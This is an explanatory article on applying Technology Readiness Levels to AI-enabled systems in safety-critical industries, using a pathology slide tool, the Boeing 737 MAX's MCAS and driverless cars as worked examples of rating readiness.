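# Technology Readiness Levels for AI-Enabled Systems in Safety-Critical Industries

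## What the nine levels are and what each one requires

A Technology Readiness Level (TRL) is a rating from 1 to 9 of how far a technology has been shown to work, and in what environment. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported a principle that might later be put to use. At level 9, the finished system works in the environment it was built for. NASA invented the scale for spacecraft, and research funders, government departments and companies have since extended it to nearly every kind of technology, including AI.

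Radiologists, pilots and construction crews now work with AI on tasks where a mistake can kill. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research on such work. It defines an AI-enabled system as "any system that contains or relies on one or more AI components", and an AI component as a distinct unit of software that performs a specific function and consists of models, data and algorithms. This definition is broad enough to include a hospital workstation with a single program that relies on a trained model.

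The same review defines a safety-critical industry as one where failure may kill or seriously injure people, seriously damage the environment, or harm plant or property. Its examples are construction, healthcare, energy, aviation, space and transportation. It defines human-AI interaction as a person directly using or engaging with AI to complete a task or achieve a goal, so a radiologist who gets help finding a tumour in an MRI scan counts as a user, but the patient in the scanner doesn't. Bach and colleagues wanted a readiness level for every system they reviewed, because the setting in which people use a system affects how they work with it. None of the 24 studies gave one, so the reviewers had to assign the levels themselves.

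### From spacecraft to research grants

NASA traces the scale to 1974, when Stan Sadin, one of its researchers, came up with a seven-step version. Formal definitions of the steps followed only in 1989. *Scaling up ideas* (Trucco, van Lopik and Zanobetti, 2025), an analysis for the European Commission, dates the concept slightly later, to the late 1970s, and the move to nine levels to the 1990s. Most later versions descend from *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a white paper by a NASA manager. Its stated purpose was to support assessments of a particular technology's maturity and consistent comparisons between different types of technology. Mankins conceded that NASA had used the approach only "on-and-off".

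Other bodies adopted the scale, including the US Departments of Defense and Energy and the Federal Highway Administration (Cummings, 2021, *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*). The European Union began using the levels in 2012 for projects it funds, according to EURAXESS, the European Commission's portal for researchers. In 2013 the International Organization for Standardization issued its own version for space systems, ISO 16290. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) describes how the scale became a tool of EU innovation policy "through various mutations".

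A space agency is usually the only buyer of what it develops, and it knows the mission in advance, so Trucco and colleagues think a linear path from idea to finished product describes space projects better than most others. A research funder, by contrast, compares bids from hundreds of fields, and EURAXESS warns that applicants declare their own level, which may differ from sector to sector.

The two most important current wordings of the levels are still closely related. NASA's version is in the systems engineering rules that its staff must follow (NASA, 2023). The EU version is in the European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026), which set out the general conditions for its research grants.

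| Level | European Commission | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Basic principles observed and reported |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated | Technology concept and/or application formulated |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Analytical and experimental proof-of-concept of critical function and/or characteristics |
| 4 | Technology validated in a lab | Component and/or breadboard validation in a laboratory environment |
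| 5 | Technology validated in a relevant environment | Component and/or brassboard validated in a relevant environment |
| 6 | Technology demonstrated in a relevant environment | System/sub-system model or prototype demonstration in a relevant environment |
| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | Actual system completed and "flight qualified" through test and demonstration |
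| 9 | Actual system proven in an operational environment | Actual system flight proven through successful mission operations |

A breadboard is a rough trial assembly of parts, named after the boards on which engineers wire up experimental circuits, and a brassboard is a sturdier version, closer to the final product. The NASA and EU scales differ first in how they treat such stages of construction. NASA's definitions specify how much of the system the team must have built at each level, from a component to a prototype to the actual system, while the EU's refer only to "technology" until level 7. At the top of the scale, NASA requires flight and the EU requires operation. For what it calls key enabling technologies, which it treats as a base for many industries, the EU also adds "competitive manufacturing" to level 9 and an "industrially relevant environment" to levels 5 and 6.

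NASA also gives much more detail than the EU, which has one line per level. For each level, NASA adds a hardware description, a software description, and a success criterion. Anyone rating an AI-enabled system should read these longer descriptions, not just the short definitions in the table. Cummings complained that the word "software" appears in none of the levels, but that is true only of the short definitions.

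Even NASA's own wording can be inconsistent. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a web page from NASA's Earth science technology office, uses "operational environment" in the heading for level 6, which would make the level almost the same as level 7. The hardware description in the same row uses "relevant environment", so the heading looks like an error. The systems engineering rules take precedence in a conflict.

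### Levels 1 to 4: the laboratory

A one-line definition gives a rater little guidance. For AI, the most useful expansion is the rubric in *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The rubric helps raters decide on a level by giving one question and a list of typical evidence for each. The authors adapted the lists from material that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed for rating projects. They chose not to rewrite each level for AI, so raters have to reinterpret some items for a system that learns from data.

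Suppose a team wants to build a tool that marks suspected tumours on pathology slides, the thin slices of tissue that a pathologist examines for signs of cancer. A scanner turns each slide into a very large digital image, and the tool outlines any region that looks like tumour. The tool handles only breast tissue. This limit matters because a technology's generality, the breadth of tasks and conditions in which it should work, affects the level the team can claim for it.

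**Level 1** requires that someone has observed and reported the basic principles. The rubric describes the environment as "back of envelope". The evidence is a research hypothesis, first observations in journals, conference proceedings or technical reports, and perhaps some mathematics that programmers might one day turn into software. For the slide tool, a published paper would be enough if it reported that the nuclei of tumour cells differ from healthy ones in ways a computer could measure in an image. No tool or design for one exists yet. Fundamental research comes before level 1 and is not on the scale.

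**Level 2** requires a concept for a specific application. Paper studies suggest that the idea is feasible, and the team has identified the basic elements of a design and knows which experiments to run. It may have tried parts of the design on synthetic data, without seriously trying to combine them. Our team might propose to cut each image into small tiles, score every tile for signs of tumour, and draw outlines around the high-scoring areas. It tests the scoring on computer-generated tiles. NASA describes the application at this level as still speculative, with no experimental proof to support it.

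**Level 3** requires analysis and experiments that demonstrate the concept. The team needs metrics, an outline of its algorithms, and laboratory experiments on small but representative data sets. It also needs an analysis showing that the technology meets a need that existing methods do not. For example, a team might take 200 real slides from one hospital's archive, train a model on some of them, and measure how many tumours the model finds in the rest. The parts work, but they do not yet form a system, because a researcher still cuts the tiles with one program and scores them with another.

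At **level 4** the components have to work together. The rubric question is whether the team has demonstrated a breadboard unit in a controlled laboratory. For software, that means a chain of modules that runs from input to output, even if the modules are joined in an ad hoc way. The team must also have learned what its end users require, analysed the data formats it must handle, and moved on to full-scale problems. The slide tool now reads a whole image and returns outlines without anyone moving files between programs by hand, and the team has run it on several thousand archived slides.

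Even if the model were highly accurate on archived pathology slides, that would still be a level 4 result. NASA defines a laboratory environment as one that does not address in any way the conditions the system will meet in use, so tests there show only that the underlying principles work. An archive is a fair equivalent because someone chose the slides, discarded the unreadable ones and knew the right answers, and no pathologist was waiting for a result.

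### Levels 5 and 6: the relevant environment

The next two levels move the technology from those sheltered conditions to ones that resemble its eventual use. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues define a relevant environment as one whose conditions simulate real ones or are close enough to them.

The rubric question for **level 5** is again about a breadboard unit, but now in a relevant environment. The team modifies its laboratory to approximate the real setting. It has settled the software architecture, coded the individual modules and tested them for bugs, and it knows how the system must connect to others. For the slide tool, engineers might set up a copy of the viewing software that hospitals use and feed it images straight from a scanner, including blurred ones and those with folded tissue. NASA adds a demanding requirement that test performance agree with what the team predicted beforehand,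 so reporting the measured accuracy alone is not enough. The team must also make new predictions for the phases that follow.

**Level 6** requires demonstrating a prototype of the system in a relevant environment, on the target platform or a stand-in for it. The prototype must handle large, realistic problems and be partly integrated with existing hardware and software. One item on the evidence list describes the setting as a "realistic environment outside the lab, but not the eventual operating environment". The slide team could invite a dozen pathologists to a simulated working day, with past cases arriving in the order and volume of a real department and the prototype marking each one. The pathologists would do their normal job, except that no patient's diagnosis would depend on it. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call this level a major step up in demonstrated readiness.

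The JRC and NASA have nearly opposite definitions of how demanding a relevant test environment should be. In the JRC rubric, a relevant environment is "typical; not necessarily stressing". NASA defines it as the specific subset of the operational environment needed to demonstrate the critical "risk" aspects of the product's performance, with a focus on "stressing" the advance in question.

The two wordings could lead to different tests of the slide tool. A team following the JRC wording could test it on an ordinary week's slides from an ordinary laboratory. A team following NASA's would first work out what is most likely to make the tool fail, perhaps faded stain, a rare type of tumour or an unfamiliar make of scanner, and then include many such slides in the test. The same software could reach level 6 under the JRC wording and fail under NASA's. NASA's reading seems better for a safety-critical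 industry, because an ordinary week may contain very few of the cases that lead to harm. But it depends on the team knowing where the risks are, and with a trained model often nobody knows that yet. A sensible test would probably include both ordinary and difficult slides.

What counts as relevant also depends on the industry, so a drug and a slide tool at level 5 have met largely different requirements. In the version of the scale that EURAXESS gives for the pharmaceutical industry, level 5 corresponds to an investigational new drug application, the request a company files before it tests a drug in people.

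### Levels 7 to 9: the operational environment

An operational environment is the real setting in which people will use the system. NASA specifies it by type of product. For spacecraft it is space, and for software the operational platform defines it. The definitions from Bach and colleagues suggest reading this broadly, so that the slide tool's environment includes a pathologist with forty cases to finish as well as the scanners and hospital computers.

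**Level 7** requires the team to have demonstrated a prototype in that setting. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues have in mind places such as a real clinical department or a vehicle. Evidence includes a successful field test and tests of each software interface under stressed and anomalous conditions. NASA expects all key functions to be available and most bugs to be gone. Its example is the small rover that the Mars Pathfinder mission carried to Mars, which worked on the planet's surface but flew as a demonstration for later rovers. The slide team's equivalent is a trial in one hospital, on that day's patients, with a version that the engineers still expect to change.

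The JRC's evidence list for level 7 is looser than the question it accompanies. One item accepts a prototype demonstrated in an "actual or simulated operational environment", but level 6 already covers simulations. A rater who relied on that item alone could not distinguish the two levels. The stricter reading is safer because the level's title, the JRC's question and NASA all require a demonstration in the operational environment itself.

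At **level 8** the system is complete. The team has thoroughly debugged the software, submitted the final architecture diagrams and demonstrated every function under simulated operating conditions. Regulators have certified and licensed the system. NASA also requires finished user, training and maintenance documentation. The slide tool is now a fixed version with a manual, and a medical device regulator has cleared it.

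**Level 9** requires that the actual system has proved itself in operation. The rubric lists as evidence a working operational concept and a system that has been installed, deployed and fully demonstrated. NASA also requires documented results from real missions and continuing software support. Continuing support is important for AI because the slide tool can get worse when hospitals replace scanners or change their stains, and someone has to notice. At this level, pathologists in several hospitals would rely on the tool for routine diagnosis, and hospital records would show how it had performed.

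The top level is not permanent. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that wide use may reveal flaws or safety problems, and that the owner may then have to withdraw the system and raters may have to reconsider one or more of its levels. One limitation of the scale, according to Trucco and colleagues, is that it assumes steady progress and makes no explicit allowance for failure or a return to earlier stages.

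### Two readings of level 8

Level 8 is harder to interpret than levels 7 and 9 because the JRC report describes it in two inconsistent ways. The rubric question is whether the system has been "qualified but not operationally demonstrated", which means that nobody has yet used it in real operation. The report's summary table, however, places level 8 in the operational environment and lists the product at that level as a "commercial product/service (certified)", which is something already on sale.

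Level 7 requires a demonstration in the operational environment, but the team can use a prototype for it. At level 8 the team tests the final product, which may differ from the prototype in many details and has not yet been demonstrated in that environment.

For spacecraft, levels 8 and 9 are easy to tell apart because a launch separates them, and everyone can agree on its date. NASA's examples for level 8 include Cassini and Galileo, its probes to Saturn and Jupiter, after engineers had qualified them but before launch. NASA also lists Cassini at level 9, as a flown spacecraft.

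A slide tool has no single launch date. The regulator may clear it in March, the first hospital may buy it in April, and by the following year fifty hospitals may have it, some using it daily and some hardly at all. Two raters following the same report can therefore disagree about its level. One uses the rubric question and concludes that the tool left level 8 when the first hospital began to use it. The other uses the table, sees a certified commercial product, and keeps it at level 8 until somebody publishes evidence of how it performs.

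The first edition of that report, *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), partly resolves the problem. It explains that "qualified" also means regulators have certified the system for deployment in an operational environment, "ready to be commercialised". Being ready for sale falls between the two readings and fits the rubric question reasonably well. On this view, level 8 is the certified final product before real use has proved it, and a hospital's purchase of a tool is not enough to bring it to level 9.

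That rule is workable, but it depends heavily on the regulator. The report that proposes it excludes regulatory delays from its scope, yet such a delay would keep a finished system below level 8. Software that a hospital writes for its own use may never need a certificate. The rater then has to decide whether thorough testing can replace one, and should record that decision because readers can't tell it from the level alone.

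### Why the levels do not average

The nine levels form an ordinal scale, so the numbers give only an order. Level 6 is further along than level 5, but the definitions don't specify how much further, and the step from 5 to 6 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. Finishing places in a race work the same way, since the winner may finish a second ahead of the runner-up, who may finish a minute ahead of third place.

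The level definitions don't cover cost, but the available evidence suggests that the steps are far from equal in cost. NASA estimates that costs multiply at nearly every step between levels 3 and 8, though the figures depend heavily on the technology. In 2008, a chief scientist at Boeing reviewed the company's past research and concluded that most projects had reached level 6 before Boeing had committed even 10% of the total funds. Anyone who took level 6 to mean two-thirds finished would have badly misjudged the budget. These figures come from aerospace, and software is cheaper to copy than an aircraft, so the proportions for a slide tool may be quite different.

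Averages have the same problem, because averaging counts every step between levels as the same size. Suppose two hospitals have two AI tools each. The first has tools at levels 3 and 9, for a mean of 6. The second has tools at levels 6 and 7, for a mean of 6.5, so it appears to be ahead. Now relabel level 8 as 12 and level 9 as 20, perhaps to reflect what those stages cost. The order of the levels is the same, but the first hospital's mean rises to 11.5 while the second's stays at 6.5, which reverses the ranking even though the tools haven't changed. The original mean of 6 is also misleading because level 6 describes a prototype tested in a relevant environment, whereas the first hospital has one experiment and one tool in daily use.

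Some summaries remain valid under any relabelling of the levels that keeps their order. A hospital can count its tools at each level, or report the share that have reached level 7 or above. The median also works when the number of tools is odd, because it is then the level of an actual tool. When the number is even, the two middle tools may be at different levels, such as 4 and 7, and the midpoint of 5.5 does not correspond to any test that has been run.

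## Deciding what exactly is being rated

A hospital that counts its AI tools by readiness level has to decide what counts as one tool. The slide tool is sold as one product, but it contains a trained model, a viewer, a link to the scanner and a routine that cuts the tiles, each with its own history. NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, the agency's guidance on establishing a TRL, treats the level as a description of the performance history of a given system, subsystem or component. The rater has to find out "what was demonstrated and under what conditions".

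That history means little until the rater has fixed four things: the unit, the intended use, the users and their setting, and the version.

A readiness level may apply to a model, a component or a whole system, and these are easy to confuse. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use "AI technology" for a method, an application area such as machine translation, a specific product or a software platform. This broad usage causes few problems in a general survey, but a buyer needs more precision, because a method can be decades old while the product that uses it is new. NASA's assessors break the product into its parts and fill in a table with a row for each system, subsystem and component. The columns record what the team has built, at what scale, and where it has been tested.

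The intended use matters because the same output can serve different decisions. A pathologist who looks at every slide anyway can treat the tool's outlines as a second opinion. A laboratory could also use those outlines to decide which slides pathologists don't need to see, and then no one would catch a tumour the tool missed. The setting can matter just as much. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that a self-driving train may be ready for an underground line or an airport but not for the general railway. The version has to cover the model's learned parameters as well as the code around them.

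A usable description of what is being rated fits in one sentence, such as "Version 2.3 of the slide tool, with its viewer, outlines suspected tumour in breast tissue for consultant pathologists who examine every slide, in hospitals that use one make of scanner." If any part of that description changes, the readiness level needs to be reconsidered.

### Readiness and breadth of use

Of the four, the breadth of the intended use is probably the easiest to leave unstated. According to Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, machine translation as such has no TRL until somebody specifies how general it is meant to be. They developed a readiness-versus-generality chart, which also appears in the journal article *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021). The vertical axis of such a chart shows the nine TRLs, and the horizontal axis shows generality, usually in three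 or four steps from narrow to broad.

Generality covers both the tasks a system can do and the conditions it can handle, such as noise or poor data. The range of tasks can itself have several parts, such as vocabulary size and number of languages in speech recognition. The paper combines all of this into one ordered scale, on which each step should include everything in the step before it. Because no standard scale exists, the paper defines the steps separately for each technology, mostly based on how it developed. For a few technologies, such as driverless cars, it borrows a scale that the field already uses.

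They then rate each step separately with the rubric, recording the highest level any research team or company has reached. They use the highest level rather than the average because competitors quickly copy digital technology through open publications, shared code and staff who change employers. A panel of specialists reviewed the results, and vertical error bars mark where doubt remained. Both axes show only order, so the lines joining the points on the chart have no meaning of their own.

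Rating the best player suits a policymaker who wants to know what is possible. It is much less useful to a hospital choosing a product that may be years behind the leader's. The argument that competitors can copy the leader is also weaker in safety-critical industries, because they can copy an algorithm quickly but not the clinical trial or the certificate.

The line falls from left to right on nearly all the charts because narrow uses reach higher levels. Robot vacuum cleaners are at TRL 9 because their makers confined them to floors. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put home robots that handle objects, such as those that fold laundry, at TRL 3 and a general household cleaner at TRL 1. A narrow use lets developers leave out the hardest situations and test fewer conditions.

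Sometimes the owner can also change the environment to suit the machine. The warehouse robots that the authors rate at TRL 9 work in areas largely closed to people, where magnetic lines or laser reflectors guide them. Robots that find their own way through an ordinary factory, possibly among staff, are rated between 7 and 9, and those that also pick up and sort goods are rated between 5 and 8. The first group's rating therefore depends partly on how the building is set up.

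Developers have an incentive to narrow the task, because a narrower task can earn a higher level. Many funding calls ask for a particular TRL, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that researchers may respond by solving a simplified version of the problem with many ad hoc adjustments. A system can also score well on a test while failing on one part of the task. In their example, a face recognition system scores 70% on a standard test, which might seem to support TRL 7, but most of its errors may involve one kind of input, such as noisy pictures. They suggest requiring a much higher score, such as 99%. Even 99% may not be enough for a slide tool if most of the remaining 1% are cases of one rare and aggressive tumour. The developer can then claim a higher level for a use that excludes that tumour, or a lower level for one that includes it.

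### The charts for inspection robots

Inspection and maintenance robots work in places that are dangerous for people, such as sewers, storage tanks and offshore platforms. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues chart ground and flying robots separately because the two markets matured at different speeds.

The chart for ground robots has four steps. In the first, a person steers the robot, interprets its pictures and controls any repair tools remotely. Companies already used such robots widely in pipes and tanks, so the chart lists this step as TRL 9. In the second, the robot helps its operator. An example is the RedZone Solo, a sewer robot that can inspect small pipes unattended, detect holes where it might get stuck and return by itself.

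Robots on the third step find their own way around a mostly unchanging site and inspect it without touching anything. Teams had tested them in many operational environments, including a competition on offshore platforms funded by the oil company Total, but the main suppliers did not yet sell them, so the authors settled on TRL 7. The fourth step adds autonomous repairs. They rated it only TRL 3, because tasks as simple as opening a valve or cutting a pipe were still research problems outside a controlled setting.

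Flying robots follow a similar pattern, with lower TRLs for more demanding tasks. Drones that only look, measure or detect gas in open areas were at TRL 9. Prototypes that also did simple work, such as pressing an ultrasonic probe against a structure or de-icing a wind turbine, were at TRL 7. Drones that could do delicate repairs, such as sealing cracks, were at TRL 2 or 3, partly because the extra equipment is heavy and shortens the flight.

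The horizontal axis means something slightly different on each chart. For ground robots, it mainly ranks how much the machine does without a person. A remote-controlled robot on the first step can drill or spray mortar, while an autonomous one on the third step can only inspect, so the third step does not include everything in the first. For drones, the first step combines remote-controlled and autonomous flight. A rater using this method should record autonomy separately from the range of tasks, especially in a dangerous industry, where the operator may be the main safeguard when the robot fails.

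These ratings are now dated. The report came out in 2022, and its method refers to the best player as of 2020. It forecast that drones that do simple maintenance would reach TRL 9 within three to five years, between 2025 and 2027, so that rating in particular needs rechecking. It put virtual assistants that could hold a professional conversation on any topic at TRL 1 to 3, but chatbots built on large language models have since brought much of that ability into daily use. These chatbots also fit poorly with the idea that narrow uses mature first, because they arrived as general products and companies are still adapting them to particular jobs.

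### The weakest part

The autonomous repair robot was at TRL 3 even though most of its parts, including mobile bases, arms and cameras, were already on sale. Under NASA's rule for such cases, a system takes the lowest TRL of any of its elements. Unlike an average, the lowest level is a valid summary of ratings on an ordinal scale. If nobody has yet integrated the elements, the system's level is lower still, and experienced engineers have to judge how much lower from the complexity of the integration.

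Cummings illustrates the rule with the Boeing 737 MAX. Versions of the 737 had flown for over fifty years, and she rates the airframe at TRL 9. She rates the new control software at "probably" TRL 5 to 6, so the aircraft as a whole could not be rated higher than that.

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, describes how MCAS failed. It relied on a single sensor, and false readings contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. Before the first crash, MCAS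 activated more than 20 times as the pilots tried to counter it.

MCAS used a lookup table of preset values, according to Bellamy (2019), who reported on a review by an international team of regulators. Engineers had taken the high-speed values from a military tanker aircraft and added low-speed values during flight testing. Although MCAS did not use machine learning, the case is relevant to AI because the weakest-part rule applies to any new component in an old machine, however it was made.

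The official record supports Cummings's main point, but her description of the software as "untested" is too strong. Boeing's pilots had tried it in a simulator, and Boeing says staff of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, observed the final version in test flights. Airlines then flew the aircraft for 17 months before the first crash. Her figure of 5 to 6 is her own estimate. A rater who applied the rubric mechanically in early 2018 could have put the software at level 9 because it was certified and in service, and the weakest-part rule would then have revealed no problem. The rule works only if the rater checks whether the tests covered the part's current job.

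NASA's point about integration fits the case better than the idea of a single faulty part. The tanker's version of MCAS used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had limited power, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX version lacked those protections. The FAA's own review (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority over the stabiliser among the safety issues, and all three concern how the software connected to the rest of the aircraft.

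The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which brought together the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reached a similar conclusion about certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). It found that the FAA's process for modified aircraft dealt effectively with separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, the integration of systems or human factors. It recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft system, in which it included the flight and maintenance crews. That is a good reason to name the users in any rating. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", yet MCAS was later left out of the manuals for airline pilots.

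NASA's wording covers any element, but a rater has to decide which ones are essential. Otherwise, a faulty reading lamp would be enough to keep an airliner from flying. A part should count as essential if the system can't do its job without it, or if its failure can cause serious harm. A rater could easily have left MCAS off the list, because its designers originally expected it to act only in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. In the slide tool, the code that matches each image to a patient is simple and involves no AI, but it is essential because if it swaps two patients, one may have surgery for the other's cancer.

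### Why a new use does not inherit the old level

Both the 737 and MCAS had a record of earlier use, which made the combination look safer than it was. NASA calls a technology with such a record a heritage system. If its architecture and environment have changed, NASA lowers its level to TRL 5, at least at first. Further analysis may justify TRL 6 or 7 if the new conditions are close enough to the old ones, but the system is no longer at TRL 9. By this rule, when Boeing moved the tanker's MCAS to the 737 MAX, it would have dropped to TRL 5, which is close to Cummings's estimate.

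A general-purpose AI model also needs a separate rating for each use. Suppose a hospital connects a language model to its patient records to draft the list of medicines each patient takes home. Millions of people already use the model to write emails, and it is at level 9 as a writing assistant. That rating doesn't cover the hospital's use, where the model has to read abbreviations that differ between wards and its draft goes to a doctor at the end of a long shift. If the model leaves out a blood thinner and the doctor doesn't notice, the patient may have a stroke.

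The rated system here is the model together with its instructions, the software that retrieves the records, and the screen on which the doctor approves the list. The millions of emails do not count towards its level. If the hospital has run this system only on a few hundred old records, it is at level 4. It would reach level 6 after a convincing demonstration in a simulated ward, and level 7 after a trial with real patients on one ward.

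In this example, the system is best rated no higher than NASA's TRL 5, because the hospital has not yet tested it outside the laboratory. The model's history still helps, since the hospital doesn't need to prove that a language model can summarise text, and other customers have probably found many ordinary bugs. This saves work at the early levels, which are the least expensive.

A manufacturer that moved its warehouse robot into hospitals would need evidence from hospitals, however many of the robots it had already sold. The robot may have an excellent record in an area closed to people, but a hospital corridor contains patients on crutches and visitors who stop without warning. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues noted that most factory robots could avoid obstacles but did not reason about where people were going. They rated work on such reasoning at TRL 6 to 7.

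### What an update does to a rating

A system can also change while its name and use stay the same. As originally designed for the 737 MAX, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a version that could move it by 2.5 degrees and also act at lower speeds. About three hours later, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, so a decision based on the old version applied to a much more powerful one. The investigators could not establish whether the pilot knew about the redesign.

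Retraining makes this problem harder. When engineers edit ordinary code, they can list the lines they changed and test whatever depends on them. Retraining can alter all of a model's parameters at once, so a model that improves on faded slides may get worse on a rare tumour. The FAA's rules allow a manufacturer not to reassess the areas of an aircraft that a change does not affect, but unaffected areas are hard to identify after retraining.

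**A new sensor** usually leads to retraining as well. Cummings gives the example of lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers who replace the lidar on a self-driving vehicle have to recalibrate and retrain all the software that combines its data with data from other sensors. She concludes that the software can't be stable while the hardware is changing. A new scanner would affect the slide tool in much the same way.

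**A change in population** can undermine a rating even if the system itself has not changed. Cummings describes language software that works for a speaker from New York but fails on the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. A tool that analyses tissue slides may have a good record in a general hospital but perform worse in a specialist centre, where unusual tumours are common. The tool keeps its readiness level at the general hospital, but the specialist centre has to gather its own evidence.

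The level definitions don't specify how many levels to deduct after a change. A consistent approach is to give the new version the highest level whose tests the team has repeated on it. Rerunning the archived slides restores level 4 and may take an afternoon. Repeating the simulated working day restores level 6, but evidence from routine use takes months to collect. Meanwhile, hospitals can keep using the old version, which remains at level 9.

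Applied strictly, this approach would prevent a system that retrains every month from holding level 9. It would also lower a system's level when the team only changed the colour of the outlines. A reasonable exception is to keep the level when the team can explain in writing why a change can't affect performance in the intended use, which is much easier for a colour change than for a retrained model. Some development processes, including Lavin and colleagues' Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, allow a formal return to an earlier stage.

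### One model, three levels

Suppose the company behind the slide tool has one trained model, which it has not changed for two years, and three raters assess it for three different customers.

| Unit | Intended use | Best evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slide tool | Outlining tumours in breast tissue for pathologists who examine every slide | Two years of routine use in 20 hospitals, with records of its performance | 9 |
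| A new product that adds sorting software to the model | Putting the breast slides most likely to show a tumour at the front of the day's queue | A prototype that a dozen pathologists used in a simulated working day | 6 |
| The slide tool | Finding breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes | Tests on several thousand archived slides | 4 |

The second rater chose a different unit. The model has a long record, but the sorting software does not, and that software is essential because a slide at the back of the queue may wait until the next day. The third rater assessed the same unit as the first, but for a different tissue, on which no pathologist has yet used the tool. All three levels are correct. If the company's brochure lists only "TRL 9", a hospital that wants to examine lymph nodes may buy a tool that has never been used outside the laboratory for that purpose.

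## From realistic tests to proven operation

TRLs 6 to 9 represent increasingly strong claims about real use. At level 6, a team claims that a prototype works in realistic conditions; at level 7, that it works in the real setting; at level 8, that the finished version has satisfied a regulator; and at level 9, that it has kept working for people who depend on it.

Evidence for one of these claims is rarely enough to establish the next. A simulated working day shows the slide team how pathologists use the tool when no diagnosis depends on it. A trial in one hospital shows how the tool performs with that hospital's scanners during the trial. A certificate shows that an outside body has examined and accepted the evidence. Only records of routine use can support level 9, and they are weak evidence unless someone counts the failures as carefully as the successes.

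Driverless cars are a good test case because much of the evidence on permits, crashes, mileage and recalls is public. Experts also rated the cars just as the first commercial services were opening, so we can compare their ratings with what happened next.

### Level 6 or level 7?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5 by how much of the driving the machine does. These grades are easy to confuse with readiness levels, but they don't measure how mature the system is. At SAE level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At SAE level 3, the driver can stop supervising but has to take over on request. At SAE level 4, the car needs no driver inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light its makers designed it for. It has to reach a safe state by itself at the edge of that domain.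 SAE level 5 has no such limits.

Cummings argued in 2021 that driverless cars were at TRL 6, not TRL 7. She used a standard from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government spending for Congress. The GAO considers the risk of developing a product acceptably low once someone has demonstrated the technology "in its final form, fit, and function within a realistic environment". Cummings thought the cars did not meet the requirements for form or environment.

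On form, she said the software could not stabilize because the sensors kept changing. Besides the new kinds of lidar, radars were due for major upgrades and new 3D cameras were coming onto the market. On environment, she argued that cars would have to drive in all weather and on bad roads to appeal to a broad market. Cars at the time were unreliable in rain and snow, had trouble when the sun was low, and often struggled where lane markings were faded or missing. Demonstrations in Arizona and California were therefore in a relevant environment, but not yet a realistic one.

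Cummings's point about sensors is weaker than it looks because it relies on the GAO's wording, which sets a higher bar for level 7 than NASA's definition does. NASA requires only a prototype at level 7, so a team that still expects to replace its lidar can reach that level. The system does not have to be in its final form until level 8.

Her point about weather is better, but it depends on the intended use. Arizona has easier conditions than many places where a privately owned car might be driven, but it is the operational environment for a taxi that serves only the suburbs of Phoenix. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service there in 2020. Level 7 was already defensible for that one service when her article came out.

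She also describes a crash that shows why the real setting matters. In Las Vegas in November 2017, the driver of a tractor-trailer backed up slowly and expected the shuttle behind to back up as well. The driver didn't know that the shuttle was driverless, and the shuttle could not reverse. Engineers can easily stage a reversing truck on a closed track, but they first have to think of it, and of a truck driver who is mistaken about the vehicle behind.

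In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues were even more cautious, placing SAE level 4 systems between TRL 4 and TRL 7, most often at TRL 5, because developers had validated most of them only in relevant environments. The exceptions included Nuro's vehicles, which delivered pizzas in Houston, and Toyota's shuttles for athletes at the Tokyo Olympics. The team put SAE level 5 no higher than TRL 4 and considered it poorly defined, since it is hard to make technical or legal sense of an unlimited set of driving conditions.

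That rating is inconsistent with the report's method. For other technologies, the report rates the most advanced system, but here it bases the main rating on the most common one. It also says that no commercial SAE level 4 system existed anywhere because no laws allowed one, yet it describes Waymo's Phoenix service as one of the field's greatest achievements. Under the method used for other technologies, the main rating should have been at least TRL 7 for driverless taxis in a few mapped suburbs, with a lower level for any broader use.

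### Driverless cars in late 2026

By November 2026 Waymo offered driverless rides in 15 US metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. On surface streets they had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers. That works out to about 3 such crashes, where average human drivers would have had about 58.

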